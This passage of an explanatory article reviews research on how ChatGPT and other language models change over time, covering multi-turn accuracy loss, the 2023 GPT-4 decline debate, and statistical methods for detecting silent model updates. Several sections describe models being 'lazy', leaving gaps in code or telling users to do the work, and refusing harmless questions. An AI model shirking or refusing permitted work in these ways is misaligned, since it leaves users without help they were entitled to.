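The post doesn't give the rates before and after. Since the later rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate was at most 67% if the 50% is a relative increase, or at most 50% if it means percentage points. Either way, the system OpenAI started from did much worse on the May test than the 95% might have led people to expect. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had designed the May test around difficult cases in which the danger became clear only gradually.

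Part of the remedy was another kind of memory, short "safety summaries" of worrying statements that ChatGPT can keep for a limited time and use in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. With these changes, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT too cautious or not cautious enough.

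### Losing track over several turns

Long conversations also affect ordinary work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do a task when the user explains it bit by bit. They split 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries, into small pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

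One task asks how long a boy needs to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight melt each hour, so he gains only 12. When the task is split across several messages, the melting may come last. A model that answers before then will get three hours and must abandon that answer when the last message arrives. In the study, models often answered too early and then relied too heavily on their first attempt.

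Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the prompt was split across several messages than when it was given complete in one. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording needed to split the prompt explains little of the loss. The reasoning models in the study did no better than the others.

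The researchers ran every task ten times to separate ability from unreliability. They defined ability, which they call aptitude, as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%.

This measure of ability is generous. If a model solves a pass-or-fail task in three runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0, so it gets the best possible score for ability and the worst for unreliability. A user, who normally has the conversation only once, has a 70% chance of getting a wrong answer.

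Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete prompts, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in split conversations, where the simulated user's wording still varied. Small differences early in a conversation can lead the model to different guesses, which later turns build on.

The simulated users were less helpful than real people in that they gave out facts one at a time, but more helpful in that they never changed their minds and always supplied everything in the end. Giving one fact per turn probably didn't cause the drop, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already much less reliable when the researchers split a task into only two pieces.

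### Results for newer models

Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for GPT-5.2. Its average over four kinds of task fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and its programming score fell from 83.2% to 39.4%. The researchers left out two of the original tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order, which should have made the conversations easier to follow. An average across recent models therefore doesn't reliably show how any one of them performs.

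Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, and argue that larger models and better training alone can't fix it. When they had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. A system that just retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o mini's score only slightly, from 53.6% to 56.5%.

Their remedy works better than their argument about training. Models do well when all the facts arrive in one message. By the last turn of a conversation the user has supplied those same facts, so models mostly have to learn to wait and to drop wrong guesses. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, partly by teaching it to hold back its answer mid-conversation. The model's accuracy on split tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

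Length alone seems to affect the strongest models less. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of assistants that must find evidence in a user's history, GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers after 80,000 tokens of conversation, while several open models did far worse. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question over several turns made all ten models it tested less reliable, by 5.1 to 7.8 points, even with retrieved documents. Their best runs stayed about as good but their worst runs got worse, so someone who tested such a system only once or twice could easily miss the decline.

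When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and taking that summary to a new chat. In ChatGPT, the user should also check the summary for the model's own guesses. The new chat should be a Temporary Chat, because memory may otherwise bring back the mistake.

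## Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared in July 2023 and was the first widely read attempt by outsiders to measure how OpenAI's models change. By then many heavy users of GPT-4 were convinced that it was getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which the company denied. The paper seemed to prove the users right. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

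The three computer scientists, from Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side in its API. They didn't test the ChatGPT app, where parts other than the model could also have changed. The table gives percentages from three of the four tests in the first version of the paper.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
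|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 numbers: is it prime? (correct) | 97.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| 50 programming problems (code accepted as written) | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| 100 sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

A lower figure is better on the sensitive questions, because the models weren't supposed to answer them. The fourth test used 467 visual puzzles, and both models improved on it by about two percentage points, GPT-4 to 27.4% and GPT-3.5 to 12.2%.

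Readers should have been suspicious when GPT-3.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about primes rose from 7.4% to 86.8% in three months, because the model probably hadn't learned to identify primes in that time. Its March accuracy was far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it was giving the same answer nearly every time.

### A test with only one right answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test without doing any arithmetic. On a test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors other than 1), it would score 50%, as would a program that always answers "composite".

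The two Princeton researchers tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, roughly 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. The researchers concluded that all four models were "equally awful" and had only changed their default guess. Kapoor later suggested in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI may have happened to fine-tune GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March.

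Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a much smaller drop than in the original result but still a large one. The March version did well above what a constant answer would score, and the June version only about matched it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were "equally awful".

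The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. About one in twenty composites in the range fit this description. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 82% of composites in the range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If the primes in the balanced set gave the same results as before, the March version must have correctly identified about 70% of the composites and the June version nearly all of them. The March version could apparently identify many easy composites but defaulted to "prime" on harder ones.

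By the same estimates, someone who tested random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 would have reached the opposite conclusion about which version was better, because only about 11% of the numbers in that range are prime.

| Numbers tested | Always "prime" | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random numbers from the range (estimated) | 11% | about 73% | about 89% |

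The June version scores higher in the last row only because it tends to answer "composite" and most of the numbers there are composite. The balanced set is the fairest of the three because a model that always gives the same answer can't score above 50% on it.

### The code that wouldn't run

The share of working code fell from 52% to 10% because the June version of GPT-4 usually put formatting marks before and after the program. Chen and colleagues had asked for "the code only" and sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, a programming practice site that runs submissions against tests. A chat window uses these marks to display the code in a box, but LeetCode treated them as part of the program, which then failed to run.

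LeetCode accepts only programs that pass its tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor weren't quite right to object that the researchers had never checked whether the code was correct. But correct programs also failed if they had formatting marks around them, so the score couldn't show whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

For the later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again. The March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose from 10% to 70%, so the new results show no decline. Some of the improvement from March to June may be luck, since there were only 50 problems and the number of correct programs rose from 26 to 35.

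Someone who copied code out of a chat window by hand would have found the June version of GPT-4 at least as good as the March one, but a company whose software passed the output straight to another program would have seen most of its requests fail. The company could fairly have complained, since the June version did not follow an explicit instruction.

Format could also make an update look better than it was. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a ready-made agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't written it in the format the agent required, so the agent returned an error.

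### The request to think step by step

The finding that GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its steps on the prime-number questions held up better than the headline numbers. The prompts told the model to "think step by step" before answering, which usually helps because written steps give it intermediate results to work from. GPT-4 wrote an average of 821 characters per answer in March and fewer than four in June, about the length of a one-word answer such as "No."

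Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it made little difference. They argued that in March GPT-4 had often only appeared to reason. For 19,997, it listed the divisors to try, then declared the number prime without trying them. The later version of the paper includes another run on 19,997 in which GPT-4 did write out the divisions. Its working wasn't reliable, though. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder", although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323.

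The steps improved the answers, whether or not they count as reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without the request, and repeated the comparison on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 68, then 100, then 1.

| Task and version | Correct without the request | Correct with it |
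|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Prime or composite, June | about 51% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 was slightly better than the March version at counting happy numbers when neither was asked to reason, but 48 points worse when both were. In the latter case, the June version usually answered that there was exactly one. GPT-4 had lost most of the benefit of being asked to reason. The main objection to the first prime test doesn't apply here, because the happy-number task has more than two possible answers.

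Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drift to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. Some of their evidence has the same weakness as the code test. Compliance with a request to answer "yes or no" in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the word. Other results are harder to dismiss, such as GPT-4's compliance with an instruction not to apologise or call itself an AI model, which fell from 74% of sensitive questions in March to 19% in June.

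The best-controlled result comes from 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of them. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, so chance can't account for the change. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was that people had confused a model's capability, which is what it can do when prompted well, with its behaviour, which is what it does with the prompt it actually gets. They argued that capabilities come from pretraining, while the fine-tuning that companies do regularly mostly changes behaviour. This distinction was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because companies have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning as well as to shape their manner.

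On this view, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the paper didn't show that the model had lost any capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that "slightly different prompts" were needed to bring the capability out. That is plausible for code, where removing the formatting marks left working programs. But they didn't report a prompt that restored the March results for primes and happy numbers.

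Capability is also hard to test, because a model that fails a task on a hundred prompts might still succeed on the next one, which would prove that it can do the task. A finding of "no evidence of capability degradation" therefore doesn't establish that the model's capability stayed the same.

A change in a model's behaviour can disrupt users even if its capabilities stay the same, because they find wording that works, save it, and build habits or software around it. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people have to write their prompts differently when the model changes. Her colleague Vishal Misra described applications that stop working as expected for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a frustrated user gets "little comfort" from hearing that the model still has the ability.

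Some of the complaints may not have been caused by anything OpenAI changed. Willison (2023) thought people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off, and that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. In a 20 July update to a blog post, OpenAI said most metrics had improved but acknowledged that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", without listing them. The users who said GPT-4 had changed were right, but the study can't show that it had become worse overall.

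### The lazy winter

In late 2023 users complained instead that GPT-4 shortened its answers, left gaps in code or told them to do the work themselves. OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's official account on 8 December that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and hadn't intended any such change.

Several users asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. The simplest explanation is that the November version was lazier from the start and people took a few weeks to notice. Consistent with this, OpenAI wrote in other posts, reported by CIO Dive, that training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different personalities and refusal behaviour, and that a fault affecting only some prompts is hard to detect. OpenAI could also have edited the system prompt in the meantime, since "the model" doesn't necessarily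 include it.

*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, published by the programming tool Aider, contains one of the few measurements from the time. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, the new model of November 2023, and the June GPT-4 on 89 code-editing tasks designed to provoke lazy edits, such as ones that replace a section of code with a comment like "add logic here". GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and the June GPT-4 scored 26%, even though 28% of the files were too long for the older model. When the models had to write their edits as unified diffs, a standard notation that lists the lines to remove and add, the scores rose to 61% and 59%.

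Both models could do far more of this work than they had been doing. Programmers had good reason to call GPT-4 Turbo lazy if they used Aider's old format, but they might have seen little to complain about with the new one. Two popular remedies, telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000, lowered the scores.

A stranger theory also spread that the model was imitating people, who tend to do less work in December, because ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the date. Rob Lynch tested this through the API by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt dated either May or December. Across 477 answers for each month, the responses averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. Using a t-test, a standard test of significance, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in four million.

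Attempts to repeat the result disagreed. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that answer lengths don't follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes, and found no difference with a more suitable test. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent replication that found one. With 477 answers in each group, the shape of the distribution matters less than Arawjo suggests. Sample size matters more, because if lengths vary as much as Lynch's figures imply, a repeat with 100 answers per month would miss a real difference of this size about a third of the time.

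A more serious limitation of Lynch's test was that it used one task and two dates, so even a real difference between the dates wouldn't establish a seasonal pattern. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer open models with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. They looked for patterns in the multiple-choice results but found no trend over the year. A date that helped one model was about as likely to hurt another as to help it.

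They measured accuracy, not effort, so they didn't test the winter theory directly. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) did measure answer length in *The Date You Didn't Set*, and found that switching between two ordinary dates changed it by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Lynch may well have found a real effect of the date and wrongly attributed it to the season.

On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor reported that, on Aider's benchmark, it was lazier than the version it replaced. In February Sam Altman said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Fortune, 2024).

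### What later studies found

Nobody has since found a general decline like the one people feared in 2023. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports tests of the product called GPT-4 on 191 questions from the British medical licensing exam. Between June 2023 and December 2024, its accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with the answer options shown and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them.

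Smaller studies give mixed results, and some of the changes they report amount to only a few answers. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 90.2% to 92.2% after 15 days, then fell to 84.3% after 180 days, while yes-or-no answers improved. The multiple-choice percentages fit a set of 51 questions. If there were 51 questions, the model got three fewer right on the last test than on the first.

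Fixed snapshots seem fairly stable over months. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested one dated version of GPT-4o on the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, about 7,000 attempts in all. Average scores varied from day to day, but the weekly averages hardly changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated a set of shopping decisions after about seven weeks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the top row more strongly.

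Daily variation is large enough to mislead anyone who tests only once. On *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs every day, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and behind it on 23 and 26 August, which could happen without either model changing. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the hidden date forward by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6%, but overall accuracy typically moved by only about two points because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

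Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their six open models themselves, but they saw something similar in a dated snapshot of GPT-5.1. Its accuracy on one test varied by up to 4 points within a week in December 2025, while repeat runs on the same day gave identical scores. They attribute the variation to the date, which OpenAI's servers add to the prompt, but other daily changes on those servers could also explain it.

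The clearest changes in recent studies concern behaviour, as in 2023. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that changed between June and August under one fixed name. By August it had begun to refuse two veterinary questions, and it reasoned before every answer, up from 59% of answers in June. One component of the bias under study halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

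Some reported drift may only be inconsistency. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly on two occasions seven weeks apart, but three successes had become errors and three errors had become successes. The researchers call this invisible drift. A model that answers about six of the tasks inconsistently could produce the same swap on consecutive days, and only repeated runs on each occasion could distinguish this from drift. Chen and colleagues did repeated runs for GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions in 2023, which makes that result easier to trust than their famous one about primes.

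## How outsiders can tell which model they are using

If ChatGPT answers a question differently in June than it did in March, OpenAI may have changed something, or the same version may have given another of its possible answers. The release notes can't always show which happened, because OpenAI may announce a change late. It accidentally shortened the thinking time on the Extended setting in January 2026 and didn't announce the change for 25 days. Outsiders can also compare large numbers of answers statistically, or check what the company has published about the model it serves.

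### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. For each new token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at *T* = 1 and 99.3% at *T* = 0.2. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request ought to produce the same answer every time.

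A model given the same prompt twice often doesn't compute exactly the same scores, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, by msuiche, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

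A common explanation for why a model can answer the same question differently was that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The AI company Thinking Machines rejected this as the main cause in 2025. Its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a processor repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times and getting exactly the same numbers each time. The post attributes the variation to the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The same question may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic depending on how busy the server is.

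The difference rarely matters for a single token. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. The answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, according to msuiche. The company then rewrote the software to do the sums in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In one test this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum.

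A provider could also process every request alone, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues report in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces how much work a server can do. Most providers therefore have a good commercial reason to accept some variation, so one changed answer is very weak evidence of an update.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models such questions hundreds of times. The models usually gave the right family name and developer, but got technical details such as their size right less than 5% of the time. When the researchers told three of these models in the system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, those three identified themselves correctly much less often.

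### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a tester asks a model to name a fruit. In March it answers "apple" three times and "pear" once, and in June it answers "pear" four times. The test has four steps:

1. Collect answers before the suspected change.
2. Collect answers to the same question afterwards, with the same settings.
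3. Measure the distance between the two sets. Here the share of "apple" fell from 75% to 0%, so the distance is 75 points.
4. Mix all eight answers together, deal them into two groups of four in every possible way, and count how often the distance is at least as large.

There are 70 ways to split the answers between the two groups, and ten of them put all three apples in one group. Chance alone would produce a gap this big 14% of the time, which is too often to conclude that the model has changed. If the tester had collected eight answers each time and got the same percentages, the figure would be 0.7%, well below the usual 5% limit.

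For long answers, the tester needs a distance that works on whole passages. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up two answers and count the positions at which they have the same token. They average this agreement within the first set, within the second, and between the two. The distance is

agreement within the first set + agreement within the second − 2 × agreement between them.

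If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal, which makes the distance close to zero.

The researchers tried this on open models that they had altered themselves. Some alterations quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and another added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. They asked the models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each. The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it would detect a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker when the alteration only reduced the weights from 32 bits to 16. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from continuations of Wikipedia text, so a tester doesn't need to guess the subject of the new training.

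In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models as served by nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run unaltered copies for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's version. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and report that none of the companies received the results before publication.

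A difference doesn't necessarily make a model worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of GPT-6 Sol to use as a reference. Testers can compare its answers with earlier ones from the same service, but they can't check whether the service originally matched OpenAI's description. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which ranks a service's words by their probability under a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 Sol either.

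### Ways to defeat a test

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider might save money without getting caught. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the quantized version even when it wrote every answer.

Other text-only methods did no better against quantization. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's writing from its quantized version's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores barely differed, with Llama-3 70B scoring 78.2% on one broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

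Users can get answers from a mix of models even when the provider is honest. ChatGPT switches people to a fallback model when they reach their usage limits, and Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A test that misses a substitution in 20% of requests is unlikely to detect a problem affecting 0.8%.

### Monitoring for a few dollars a year

Some APIs return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model used to choose each token. They contain far more information than the chosen word alone. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, a tester who sees only the answers needs a few hundred of them to notice, but the log probability shows the change almost at once.

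In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. The rounding differences make the log probabilities fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them and applies a shuffling test like the one above. The researchers compared it with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model higher for change than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

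| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Test from Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's API, although GPT-4o appeared to change on Microsoft's Azure service. Finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring implies a rate of at most about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence and if changes occur independently, compared with an average of 0.86 across all providers. The researchers also set a high threshold for calling something a change, so they may have missed small ones.

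The researchers couldn't confirm most of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software, and it may miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as its length. It also works only if the provider allows it. Just 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

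Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model by using prompts on which it is almost undecided between two words. At temperature 0, even a tiny change to the model can settle such a tie. To find these prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. Three attempts reveal a perfectly even tie 75% of the time. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later repeats each prompt three times to see whether both words still appear.

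When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses to it match by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers used five prompts because all five produce matching responses by chance only once in 1,024 checks. With hourly checks, that would still cause eight or nine false alarms a year, so in their live trial they counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

The method reached a detection score of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.88 for $67. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word the model wrote was not visible.

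Tests that depend on setting the temperature or seeing log probabilities are hard to use in the ChatGPT app, where users can do neither. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks more promising because it uses ordinary questions. The tester asks a model five questions, 50 times each, and every question has it pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices works like a fingerprint. The researchers built the method to catch resellers who charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. In tests across 16 models, its verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined most closely. An audit of GPT-6 Sol cost about 3.5 cents, after a one-time cost of 69 cents to record its fingerprint from OpenAI's API.

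The fingerprint also depends on the system prompt. When the researchers added a neutral persona or a long neutral passage to GPT-6 Sol's system prompt, the test flagged it as a different model every time. ChatGPT always has its own system prompt, so someone who compared the app with the API's fingerprint would probably find a mismatch even if OpenAI served the same snapshot in both.

### How many prompts a test needs

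These detectors can show that something changed, but most users want to know whether a particular behaviour did. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless medical questions and a tester wants to know whether an update has doubled that to 4%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

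where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the bracket is 0.058 and the denominator 0.0004, so *n* is about 1,140.

With 500 prompts per version, the tester would miss the doubling more often than not. Common behaviours need far fewer prompts, with an increase from 20% to 40% taking only about 80. Testing quickly becomes impractical for rare behaviours, since detecting an increase from 0.2% to 0.4% takes almost 12,000.

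The formula assumes that each answer comes from a different prompt. Asking 57 questions 20 times each also gives 1,140 answers, but a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,140 answers estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 109 independent ones would.

Testers who check more behaviours get more false alarms. Someone who tests 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change in a model that hasn't changed. Testers who find a single striking result in a broad survey should therefore run a second test with new questions.

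### What providers disclose

If outsiders can't identify a model from its answers, the provider could tell them which one it is. *Silent Updates* (Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies on how well they document changes after a model's release. Its August 2026 scorecard has 29 questions for companies that serve their own models, such as whether users can choose a fixed version and whether the changelog mentions changes in behaviour. The evidence came from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary use of the APIs.

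OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, so the low scores don't come from a general lack of testing.

None of the nine companies lets an outsider use an API response to confirm which published evaluation describes the model that produced it. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

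OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't identify the version either, because they cover the whole service. An auditor who finds more unsafe answers than the card reports can't tell whether OpenAI's figures were wrong, the model has changed, or the two tests involved different models from the start.

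Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one users get. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, though some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions. Users still have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves that snapshot.

The result was zero out of nine because Abraham and Bucknall require a way for outsiders to confirm that a company serves the model it tested. Without one, a company fails even if it tested exactly that model and named the snapshot correctly. Abraham and Bucknall point to the hosting company Replicate, which labels each version of a model with a hash, a code computed from its contents. Users can easily request the same version again, but if they can't inspect the files, they still have to trust that Replicate runs the version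 the label describes.

Special hardware could provide stronger proof. Cai and colleagues tested a processor that runs a model in a sealed area and can certify which software and weights it has loaded. With 64 simultaneous requests, using the sealed area reduced the text handled per second by about 3% but increased the wait for the first word by 16%. They tested one small model on one processor, far below ChatGPT's scale. Providers would also have to agree to install such a system.

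The individual scores deserve some caution because one person assigned them all. A co-author then checked the evidence, but nobody scored the companies independently. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the nine companies document behaviour changes for each version, giving four in the text and three in the code beside it. It also calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider, which is true only by percentage, because Cohere has no chatbot and its 22 points are out of 35. None of this affects the zeros, for which the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

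### Research done "with ChatGPT"

A paper that says only "we used ChatGPT in March" leaves out the plan, model, thinking time, memories and system prompt behind the answers, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough for readers to reconstruct these details.

Researchers can still report a good deal that readers would otherwise never know:

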